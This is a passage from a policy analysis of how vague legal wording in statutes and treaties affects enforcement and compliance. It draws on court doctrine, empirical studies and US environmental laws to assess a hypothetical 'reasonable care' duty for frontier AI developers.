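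Judges can strike down a penalty because the offence is too vague. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to make clear to ordinary people what it forbids, and to give police and prosecutors enough guidance that they can't enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that raised the minimum sentence to fifteen years for some repeat offenders, including those whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that phrase, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, without looking at what the defendant had done.

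The justices added that they did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. A "reasonable care" standard would usually work this way. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, in laws that impose civil fines, and in laws that require the government to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. They are stricter when a law may restrict speech, and some developers would argue that publishing a model is speech.

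The doctrine gives the accused company an argument in the very cases where sponsors want the law to deter. If A wants prison terms, it is safer to attach them to breaches of a specific rule or order that the agency has already issued. Until the agency issues one, a company that breaches the open-ended duty faces only the milder penalty.

### Betting on judges

Courts cited *Chevron* about 450 times a year. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) counted more than 400 citations of *Loper Bright*, the ruling that overturned it, in the first six months. The effect on outcomes is less clear. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* found that agencies won 57% of disputes about their statutory authority, down from about 70% under *Chevron*, and that courts applied the new ruling inconsistently. The center supports stronger regulation and regrets the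 drop. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which wants less regulation, accepts the figures in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) as a sign that the ruling is working as it should.

Justice Department lawyers see less change. One told tax specialists that agencies' win rates were "pretty consistent". Another said appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' interpretations, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026). These lawyers' job is to defend agencies, and "mostly" is compatible with 57%. Win rates are also a poor guide in general, as *Deference Realities* (2026) warns in a study of about 500,000 published appellate cases. Agencies may write more cautious rules when they expect less deference, and then win as often as before while regulating less.

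The invented bargain shows how much a drop of this size would matter. Bloc A votes yes if the chance that the strict reading will apply is above 1/6, and Bloc B votes yes if that chance is below 0.4. Suppose the agency is equally likely to choose either reading, only developers sue, and the loose reading applies whenever they win.

| Chance that judges uphold a strict rule | Chance that the strict reading prevails | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Result |
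|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Passes |
| 57% | 0.285 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Passes |
| 30% | 0.15 | −0.2 | 2.5 | A votes no |

The third row might apply if judges treated outside testing as a major question. The fall from 70% to 57% reduces A's expected gain by about a third, which isn't enough to defeat the bill.

The odds also depend on which judges hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* found that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labor law, won 62% of its cases before all-Republican-appointee panels, nearly 30% less than before all-Democratic-appointee panels. The sponsor of an AI bill once had to guess who the next president would be, and now also has to guess who will be on the bench in ten years. Presidents appoint judges for life, so a bloc that has recently won several elections may be confident of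 the courts even if it expects to lose the next one.

Judges haven't become less deferential everywhere. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) describes *Urias-Orellana*, an asylum ruling, as expanding deference and narrowing judges' review.

### Will Congress write more clearly?

Senator Eric Schmitt, writing on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, blames *Chevron* for inviting Congress to write vague laws. If he is right, overruling *Chevron* should lead to clearer ones. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright’s Penalty-Default Rule* gives a reason to expect this. A penalty default is a rule that applies when people don't choose their own, and it is unwelcome enough to make them choose. If vague words leave Congress's policy to judges, legislators should prefer to settle the point themselves or name an agency to settle it.

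Most respondents to the staff survey did not regard deference as the reason for ambiguity, which counts against part of this account. The account also requires the penalty to fall on the people drafting the law. A bloc that trusts judges more than the next president may now like vague wording better than before. And since nobody has much experience of how judges will treat an AI law, each bloc can more easily persuade itself that they will take its side. Vague bargains were easiest to strike when each bloc believed this.

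So far there is little sign of change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) reported in August that no chamber, committee or drafting office had changed how it writes delegations. The Senate drafters' manual had not had a public update since February 1997. Agencies also seem to have been slow. When the senators in the Post-Chevron Working Group asked 101 agencies how they were adapting, 20 never replied and 27 said little more than to consult the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This evidence is about procedures, so a count of vague clauses in bills before and after June 2024 would test the claim more directly.

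Reformers mostly want clarity about who decides, which is easier to get than agreement on the policy. Dudley (2025), a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told a Senate committee that Congress should write laws more clearly, though not necessarily more prescriptively. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a standard clause that names the agency, lists what its rules must cover, and sets a deadline and an expiry date. A and B could use this clause without agreeing on outside testing by leaving testing off the list and giving the agency the power to decide. But they would have to say openly that they were leaving the decision to the agency, so B would know whose election could affect it.

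### How the European Union fills gaps

Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, any EU law that lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement it through "delegated acts" has had to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Under standard clauses agreed in 2016, the power typically lasts either five years, with automatic renewal, or indefinitely. The Commission must consult experts, and then the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, usually has two months to block the act. They rarely do, but the veto gives a bloc that regrets the original compromise a second vote. The US Congress used to reserve similar vetoes, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber could not overturn executive decisions.

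In the EU, only the legislature can decide a law's "essential elements". In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules on patrolling sea borders because they involved political choices that legislators should have made. This limit resembles the US major questions doctrine, but Congress can normally delegate a major question by saying so clearly, while EU legislators can't delegate an essential element however clearly they write.

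Technical standards fill many of the remaining gaps. An EU product safety law may state a broad requirement, and the Commission then asks private standards bodies to work out the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirement. Companies can comply in other ways, but following the standard is usually cheapest. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so the regulated industry helps decide what the broad words require. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law, which lets it interpret them.

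National courts refer disputed wording to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation then binds all member states. Its judges defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments but decide the meaning of the law themselves. They rely heavily on the law's purpose, which they often take from the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of every EU law. Indirect framing is therefore riskier there than in the United States. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies on delegated acts, technical standards and the Court of Justice to define its open terms.

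## Do people comply less with flexible wording?

The people bound by an open phrase have to act on it before agencies and courts interpret it, and many such phrases never reach a judge. The calculations for the two blocs assumed that developers would do whatever the prevailing reading of "reasonable care" required. If developers followed the strict reading so grudgingly that it was worth only 5 to bloc A instead of 10, A's expected gain from a 0.3 chance of that reading would fall from 1.6 to 0.1.

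Measuring the effect of wording on compliance is hard because negotiators usually save flexible language for provisions that people would resist anyway. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, scored five agreements on the ozone layer and the climate for precision and followed countries' decisions on them from 1980 to 2018. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and ratifying a vague one was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. But the precise Montreal Protocol phased out a class of industrial chemicals, while the looser Paris Agreement calls for changes in how countries produce energy. Five texts are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the size of the task.

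### A text that governments had no time to weaken

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) study a text that mostly avoids this problem. In 1991 the United Nations held a three-day workshop in Paris on national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor how a government treats people. The 50 participants came from 35 countries, few of them represented governments, and hardly anyone expected an agreement. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, known as the Paris Principles, unchanged and without a vote.

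The drafters wrote that institutions "shall" have some safeguards and "may" have others, and they left some out entirely. Much of this variation was accidental. For example, the drafters knew little about Latin American ombudsmen, so features typical of those offices tended to get weak wording or were left out.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution. They classed eight as firmly worded in the Principles and nine as flexibly worded, meaning vague, optional or conditional. The Principles did not mention the other five. The firm and flexible groups looked similar beforehand. Institutions founded before the workshop had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64% of those that got flexible wording. Experts also rated the two groups equally hard to put in place.

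Among institutions founded after the workshop, the chance of including a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles didn't mention it and 0.74 if the wording was firm. Flexible wording did no better than silence. The gap was widest in authoritarian states, where the chance was 0.42 for an unmentioned safeguard and 0.81 for a firmly worded one. A comparison with older institutions gives a similar picture:

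| Type of state | Wording | Chance of inclusion, founded before Paris | Founded after Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Firm | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Democracy | Flexible | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian | Firm | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Authoritarian | Flexible | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Linos and Pegram suspect that authoritarian governments wanted credit for meeting the standard but didn't want strong monitors, so the governments did what outsiders could easily check and put less effort into the rest. A network of the monitoring institutions encouraged this by giving an "A" grade to those with all the firmly worded features.

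The fall from 0.64 to 0.44 is the most alarming result but also one of the least reliable. It compares different countries, only 30 of them authoritarian, and safeguards that the Principles never mentioned also became rarer in those states, though not significantly. Authoritarian governments that founded institutions later may have adopted fewer safeguards wherever no firm wording applied. It is therefore safer to conclude that flexible wording had no effect than that it did harm. A companion article, Linos and Pegram's *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016), found that institutions founded after the UN's endorsement had just as many safeguards overall as earlier ones, so the firm wording may have changed which safeguards governments chose more than how many.

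Chile shows how a politician can use flexible wording to justify doing less. Of the institutions founded before the workshop, 94% could hear complaints from individuals, but the Principles said only that an institution "may" do so. When Chile created its institute in 2009, a minister defended leaving this power out by saying that the Principles didn't treat it as essential. Human rights advocates ended up arguing against applying the international standard strictly, because the regional custom was more demanding. The omission probably mattered, since Linos and Pegram's *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) found that complaint handling is particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support.

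Linos and Pegram's study provides limited evidence about a phrase like "reasonable care", for two reasons. They sorted the safeguards mainly by the verbs "shall" and "may", so they were largely comparing duties with options, whereas "Developers shall take reasonable care" is a duty with vague content. They also looked at what governments wrote into the institutions' founding documents, which is easier to change than what officials do. Flexible wording may also have a benefit that doesn't appear in the data, which cover only countries that created an institution. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created theirs sooner if the firm provisions had been softer.

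### Old words and new technology

Firm wording has its own weakness when the thing it regulates changes. Canfil tested this in a randomized trial with 450 legal professionals and advanced law students from 62 countries, most affiliated with leading American law schools. Of the participants, 41% had legal practice experience. A writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes gave them a reason to work hard, and the median participant spent more than two hours on a task meant to take thirty minutes.

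Each participant wrote an opinion on whether an imaginary treaty from 2029 restricted a new satellite called XNS. The treaty let each country have only 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and another one would have put the inventing country over its limit. Canfil varied three things at random, which made eight versions:

- **The satellite.** The ordinary version differed from older satellites only in small ways. The novel version followed a path that never quite repeats, around the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
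- **The wording.** The specific text covered satellites orbiting a "planetary barycenter", a planet's center of mass. The looser text referred to any "gravitational centerpoint", and some of its other clauses were vague.
- **The client.** Some participants advised a neutral registration office. Others advised the inventing country's government, which called the satellite a top national priority.

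Participants then rated the satellite on a seven-point scale from confidently permitted to confidently restricted. When the satellite was ordinary, they readily applied the specific text, with an estimated effect of +1.659. When the satellite was novel, the estimate for the specific text was −4.837. This must be a very large difference between groups, since no group's average could be that low on a seven-point scale. Under the looser text, participants tended to restrict both satellites. Working for the government instead of the neutral office changed the answers by only −0.272, which Canfil could not distinguish from zero.

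Canfil's explanation starts from how people sort things into categories. When a term is general, a reader asks whether the new thing belongs to the category it names. If a gravitational centerpoint is any point that something orbits, the answer is yes even for an odd orbit, and a lawyer who wants to say no has to invent an exception. International law usually permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, so a broader prohibited category also leaves less permitted. A vague term instead requires a judgment of degree. Two lawyers can give opposite answers without either losing credibility, so each can choose the answer that suits the client.

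The written opinions fit the first half of this account. Among participants who favored restriction, those advising the neutral office tended to rely on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers warned more about its credibility.

The trial didn't test the second half, because no group read a text with only vague clauses. The looser treaty mixed two general clauses with two vague ones, so the trial shows that general words can keep readers in agreement even next to vague ones. A dispute over drug patents better illustrates vague words leading readers to disagree. The 1994 world trade agreement on intellectual property allows "appropriate measures" against the abuse of patents but doesn't define "appropriate measures" or "abuse". Argentina's law treated anti-competitive practices as abuse, while Brazil's included a patent holder's failure to use the patent. The United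 States brought complaints against both countries in June 2000, and all three governments settled before any ruling.

The small effect of the client may not hold in other settings. Prizes went to the opinions that the judges found clear and persuasive, whereas a company's lawyer depends on a client who can hire somebody else. The government also had only two options, to launch the satellite or not. Where a client can do more or less of something, Canfil expects lawyers to choose the interpretation that most benefits the client and that they can still defend.

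### Tear gas and novichok

Alongside the trial, Canfil examines two treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything analogous. In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new, much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. US officials argued that the gases were humane because they rarely killed, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, walked through a cloud of the gas in public. Few people abroad accepted this argument, and close allies complained.

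The United States had helped write the protocol but never ratified it. When President Richard Nixon's staff decided in 1969 that joining would strengthen their position in talks on a new treaty, a review found that most opinion favored the stricter interpretation. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American one. President Gerald Ford eventually renounced first use of the gases in war, with some defensive exceptions, and the United States joined in 1975. The unpopularity of the Vietnam War contributed to that decision, but the protocol's general wording also left American lawyers without a credible argument for an exemption.

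The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is over 200 pages long and lists particular chemicals in schedules. The Soviet Union had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, known as novichok, and kept them out of the negotiations. No schedule listed novichok when attackers used it to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed an update that covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, while Russia wanted to limit the same families to seven molecules. The new list took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a variant that the new list didn't cover.

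Article II of the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, so poisoning someone with novichok was already illegal. Canfil therefore goes too far in concluding that the convention's precision let Russia escape an accusation of breach. The convention's schedules of listed chemicals mainly determine which ones governments must declare and inspectors routinely check. The list failed to keep up, as Canfil's theory predicts, but the general ban still applied. The lesson for drafters is that a general prohibition and a detailed list serve different purposes, and the convention would have been worse with only one of them.

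### Companies that write their own meaning

Companies can decide privately what a law means, whereas governments argue about treaties in the open. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how American employers did this. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts, didn't clearly define it. Employers had to work out for themselves how to comply.

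*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies to show that they took civil rights law seriously, although no statute explicitly required these. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended these measures to one another until they became normal. Managers also changed the purpose of the measures, for example by widening "diversity" to include styles of dress or by treating racism as a clash of personalities. Employers' lawyers then presented the policies in court as evidence of fairness, and judges began to accept them. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organizations that the law regulates end up defining what it means.

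Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted the opinions in which a judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fairness without checking whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it didn't. The share of such opinions in trial courts rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

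*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Each policy that a judge accepted at face value cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, nearly as much as a policy that the judge had examined and found adequate. One such policy would lower an employee's chance of winning from 43%, the average, to about 20%. The effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. In one New York case, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

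These opinions can't show what caused what, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the policy only as support. Krieger and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which was just as strong in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. The sample also contains no clearer law for comparison, which is a more serious limit for the question of wording. Employers might have responded to a precise definition of discrimination with empty procedures too.

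Some procedures did help. Krieger and colleagues point to earlier research on agreements between companies and the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. The agreements increased the number of women and minorities in management, while common measures such as diversity training did little. The agreements worked better because they set targets that someone outside the company could check and enforce.

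In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection. Drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products, Waldman argued that trainings, audits and paper trails were standing in for actual protection. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) summarized the complaint as a legal system that hands enforcement to the companies it regulates. Some settlements with the Federal Trade Commission require a company's encryption to meet "industry standards", which the industry largely writes. Waldman's evidence shows how people inside these companies work, but it doesn't measure how often these measures replace protection. The argument is also difficult to make when a law never specifies how much privacy is enough, because critics then have no agreed standard for saying that a company's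 version falls short.

### Would frontier developers behave the same way?

None of this research looked at AI companies, and each part of it bears on a different part of an AI law.

Canfil's results are most useful for deciding which systems a law covers. The invented clause applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. If a developer found a way to train an equally dangerous model for $60 million, the clause wouldn't cover it, much as the schedules didn't cover novichok. A broader term, such as any model that can give usable instructions for making a pathogen, would probably still apply, and the developer's lawyers would find that hard to deny. But how much care counts as reasonable is a matter of degree, and there Canfil predicts that lawyers will pick the cheapest interpretation they can defend.

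The human rights study bears on laws that mix firm duties with loose ones. Suppose a statute requires a developer to publish a safety plan by 1 March and to take reasonable care. If developers behave like the authoritarian governments, they will publish excellent plans on time and put less effort into taking care. Frontier developers seem to meet the main condition for this, since they find the duty burdensome but want to be seen complying. But the Paris Principles carried no penalties, while a developer that ignored "reasonable care" could face a lawsuit or a fine. Linos and Pegram also think their finding about flexible wording may hold less well when those bound by a text had more say in writing it, and developers lobby hard on AI bills. The loose duty would very likely have some effect. That effect may be weakest on the worst risks, though, because the penalty would come only after a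 catastrophe, and the damage could far exceed what the company is able to pay.

Edelman's findings come from the most similar setting, with American companies, statutes and judges. The main difference is the number of companies. No agency could visit every employer in the country, but a small staff could read every frontier developer's safety plan and question the people who wrote it. Having few companies is also a disadvantage, because they could agree on standard procedures faster. Employers took decades to settle on theirs, but a handful of developers that hire from one another could do so in a year or two. A judge who wanted to know what is normal in the industry could look only at those developers' practice.

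Judges were also most likely to accept employers' procedures at face value when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as a manager's motive. In a discrimination case, they could at least compare how the company had treated two workers. A judge deciding whether an AI developer took enough care to prevent a disaster that has never happened would have no such comparison, and the developer's written policies would be the easiest evidence to find. Test results from an outside laboratory would give the judge other evidence, but a developer has little reason to commission them if the statute requires only reasonable care.

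## What happened to vague environmental laws?

In three American environmental statutes, Congress used vague words to set how much companies had to do. All three are more than forty years old, which is long enough to see how those words have been applied.

| Statute | What Congress left open | Who filled the gap | Direction | Did Congress come back to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act (1970) | How far "air pollutant" and "welfare" reach | The Supreme Court, then the EPA under successive presidents | Stricter from 2009, looser in 2026 | Never changed the definition for greenhouse gases |
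| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | What counts as an "unreasonable risk" | The EPA and an appeals court | Looser | Yes, after 40 years |
| Superfund (1980) | Whether one polluter can owe the whole bill | Trial and appeals courts | Stricter | Yes, after 6 years, and kept the courts' rule |

Legislators sometimes mislead people about why they left a gap. *Legislative Intent* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing as McNollgast, 1994) offers a way to sort their remarks. A remark is good evidence if the speaker gave something up by making it, or if colleagues could punish the speaker for lying. Anything else is "cheap talk". Remarks also count for more if they come from a member who could have stopped the bill.

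### The Clean Air Act and the climate

Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires the head of the EPA to set exhaust standards for new vehicles, covering any "air pollutant" that in his "judgment" contributes to pollution endangering "public health or welfare". The 1970 definition of an air pollutant was nearly circular ("an air pollution agent or combination of such agents"). In 1977 Congress added that the term included any physical, chemical, biological or radioactive substance that enters the air. The definition of welfare, also from 1970, includes effects on "weather, visibility, and climate".

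Legislators deliberately chose broad words because they expected scientists to find new pollutants. It is less clear whether they had global warming in mind. President Lyndon Johnson had told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but the debates of 1970 were mostly about smog, soot and carbon monoxide. There is no sign that anyone left out the word "climate" to win votes, so the definition was general more than strategically ambiguous.

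When the same legislators knew what they wanted, they set numerical limits. They required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. The industry called this impossible and won several postponements, but it adopted the catalytic converter and had largely met both limits by 1981.

In 1999 a group of environmental organizations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that carbon dioxide was not an air pollutant under the Clean Air Act and that regulating it would be unwise anyway. Massachusetts and other states joined the organizations in court, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) they won by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who had also written the *Chevron* opinion, wrote for the majority that the act's definition of an air pollutant was unambiguous. He accepted that Congress might not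 have foreseen global warming, but thought it had chosen broad words so that the act would not become obsolete. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that air pollution meant dirty air near the ground and that the majority's reading covered everything airborne.

The ruling settled that the act covered greenhouse gases, but it did not order the EPA to limit them. The agency had to decide from the science whether the gases endangered people, or give a good reason for not deciding. In December 2007 its staff emailed a draft finding to the White House, where officials chose not to open the message. The EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, under President Barack Obama, and the first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010.

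The general definition did not fit with numbers elsewhere in the act. A factory or large building needs certain permits if it emits more than 100 or 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, which is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide. The EPA calculated that the number of sites needing one type of permit would rise from under 15,000 to about six million, so it raised the thresholds for greenhouse gases to 75,000 and 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not change the numbers in the statute. It also ruled that greenhouse gases alone could not make a site need these permits, although the EPA could limit them at sites that needed a permit for other pollutants. The EPA also struggled to use the act to regulate power plants, as *West Virginia v. EPA* showed, and no existing plant has ever had to cut its carbon dioxide to meet a federal limit.

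Congress never settled the question of the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. In 2009 the House passed a separate climate bill to cap emissions, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2011 the House voted to take away the EPA's authority, but a similar Senate proposal got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) stresses that Congress has never rejected that authority and has built on it in later laws.

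On February 12, 2026, the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and, with it, every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. According to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, the agency dropped its earlier scientific objections in the final rule and relied on legal arguments. One is that greenhouse gases are not among the pollutants the act lets it regulate, which is close to Scalia's view. Another is the major questions doctrine.

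A coalition of 17 groups challenged the repeal within days (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*), and states followed in March. The repeal still took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Watts Up With That?, a blog opposed to climate regulation, complained that the appeals court had set no timetable for the main arguments by mid-August. In September the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. Neither dispute had produced a final ruling by December 8. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the vehicle case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices from the 2007 majority remains.

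Under *Loper Bright*, if the courts accept the EPA's reading as the best one, a later president can't restore the finding with a new rule.

Because an earlier Congress had written about smog in general terms, carmakers had to meet federal climate standards for about fifteen years that Congress could not have passed as a new law. But the act left too much to the administrator's judgment for the standards to last. The EPA took ten years to answer the 1999 petition with a finding, and a new administration withdrew it in one year. This isn't hollowing out, since nobody in 1970 promised to protect the climate. It suggests that broad coverage is most useful when the law also states what must happen once something is covered.

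In 1972 Judge John Pratt interpreted another vague phrase in the act as requiring the EPA to stop areas with clean air from becoming dirtier, although no specific provision required this. McNollgast thinks the ruling relied mainly on cheap talk in the legislative record. Congress nevertheless made the policy an explicit part of the act in 1977.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers industrial chemicals that laws on food, drugs and pesticides leave out. It let the EPA restrict or ban a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The agency had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately and support its rule with "substantial evidence".

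The House and Senate had each passed versions in the early 1970s, but they could not agree on how closely the EPA should screen chemicals before companies sold them. When the House committee reported the 1976 bill, it wrote that it had not tried to define an unreasonable risk, because the decision called for judgment about probability and severity. By McNollgast's standards, this is good evidence that Congress deliberately left the term undefined, since a committee that misleads its colleagues in a report can be punished for it later. Congress also gave each side a statement of purpose to point to. In the Congressional Research Service's (2009) summary, the EPA should regulate chemicals that present an unreasonable risk, and do so without creating unnecessary barriers to innovation.

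Some 60,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without review. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) describes how people mistook this for approval, while the EPA spent its early years building an inventory and writing reporting rules. The agency often had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order the tests needed to find out. In 1980, four years after the act passed, Congress's auditors concluded that "neither the public nor the environment are much better protected" (quoted in *Superfund at Square One*, 1981).

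Asbestos was the main test. Everyone agreed that it caused cancer. The EPA spent ten years on the problem, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban.

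The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to how the EPA had chosen its remedy. Congress had listed measures from warning labels to a complete ban, and the court read "least burdensome" to mean that the EPA had to show that each milder measure would fall short. The agency had mostly compared a ban with doing nothing. The judges also faulted it for not examining the dangers of substitutes, such as whether cars with asbestos-free brakes might crash more often, and they thought some of the costs were out of proportion. For example, the EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and the court did not believe that Congress would call that reasonable.

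Afterwards, only new uses of asbestos and a few existing products remained banned (EPA, *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*). Rothschild (2024) writes that lawyers long considered the act a dead letter, and that the agency stopped trying to ban chemicals under it after the ruling. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported EPA officials' explanation that the legal standard for proving an unreasonable risk was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying. By 2009, according to GAO, the EPA had restricted five existing chemicals in 33 years, while the inventory listed about 82,000.

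That ratio exaggerates the failure, because the inventory includes many harmless chemicals and many that nobody makes any more. The asbestos case shows the failure better, because an agency that couldn't ban a proven carcinogen after a decade of work had little chance of banning a chemical with less evidence against it.

In the same act, Congress wrote clearer rules for one of the five restricted chemicals, PCBs, which are oily compounds used in electrical equipment. It ordered manufacturing to end within about two and a half years, with narrow exceptions, and did not require the EPA to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The agency wrote generous exemptions, an environmental group sued, and in 1980 an appeals court struck down several of them for being looser than the statute allowed. People who wanted stricter rules could enforce the clear text on PCBs, whereas the phrase "unreasonable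 risk" mainly helped those who wanted looser ones.

Vagueness was only part of the problem. "Unreasonable" was open enough to support a ban on asbestos, but judges weakened the law by combining it with "least burdensome" and "substantial evidence", which together made every uncertainty count against the agency. GAO identified both problems in 1994, noting that the act did not define an unreasonable risk and that the EPA had to show with substantial evidence that a rule's benefits justified its costs.

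The history of the 2016 amendment supports this view. States had begun to regulate chemicals themselves, and manufacturers came to prefer one national system to many local ones. The House passed the amendment by 403 votes to 12. Congress deleted "least burdensome" and told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency now considers cost only when it chooses a remedy. Congress also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before companies make it, but it still did not define "unreasonable risk".

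The EPA has made slow progress since then. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency finished the first step for its first ten chemicals on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. In 2024, however, it issued final rules restricting five chemicals, as many as it had restricted in the act's first four decades. One rule banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, 33 years after the court ruling. Companies have challenged these rules, and the EPA began reconsidering some of them after the 2024 election. The act also lets citizens petition the EPA to act on an unreasonable risk and then sue. In one such case, a federal judge in California found in 2024 that fluoride at the usual level in drinking water posed an unreasonable risk, and the EPA appealed.

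From 1976 to 2016, the act met the test for hollowing out because it remained in force and its sponsors had publicly promised control over dangerous chemicals, but manufacturers of old chemicals had to change very little.

### Superfund

Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980, after a series of scandals over buried toxic waste. The law created a $1.6 billion fund to clean up dangerous sites. It also let the government recover the money from the companies responsible, including site owners and the companies that produced the waste or chose where to take it.

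The fight was over how much each company should owe. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. Under joint and several liability, the government can collect the whole bill from any one of the companies involved. Suppose a cleanup costs $30 million, a company sent 1% of the waste, and the others are bankrupt. That company would pay $300,000 if each owed only its share, but under joint and several liability it pays the full $30 million and has to look for others to share the cost.

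The Superfund bill that the House approved in September 1980 named strict, joint and several liability, and so did an earlier Senate version. The sponsors removed the words, largely because industry objected, according to *Superfund at Square One*. The Senate passed the compromise on November 24, with little time left before Republicans, who had just won the presidency and the Senate, took over in January. The House had to accept the Senate's text or lose the bill. This is better evidence than most that vaguer wording helped a law pass, because the sponsors removed explicit wording from an existing version.

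The term "strict liability" no longer appeared in the law, but the sponsors kept the standard through a cross-reference. The law defines liability as the standard that applies under section 311 of the federal water pollution act, and several appeals courts had already ruled that section 311 imposed strict liability. The law has no provision on joint and several liability.

A court first considered the Superfund law's silence on joint liability in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (1983). The government had sued 24 companies over a waste site in Ohio, and they asked Judge Carl Rubin for an early ruling that none could owe more than its share. Government lawyers argued that the text plainly made the companies jointly liable. Rubin thought it was ambiguous and turned to the legislative record.

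Rubin found two accounts of the deletion. Senator Jesse Helms had told the Senate that the bill did not in itself create joint and several liability. Senator Jennings Randolph, a sponsor, had said that the change did "not reflect a rejection of the standards in the earlier bill", and that judges would decide the matter under the common law, the body of rules that courts have built up from past cases. Rubin gave Helms's account little weight because Helms had opposed the bill. He acknowledged that a deletion usually suggests that Congress did not want the deleted rule, but concluded that Congress had deleted this one only to avoid applying it in every case.

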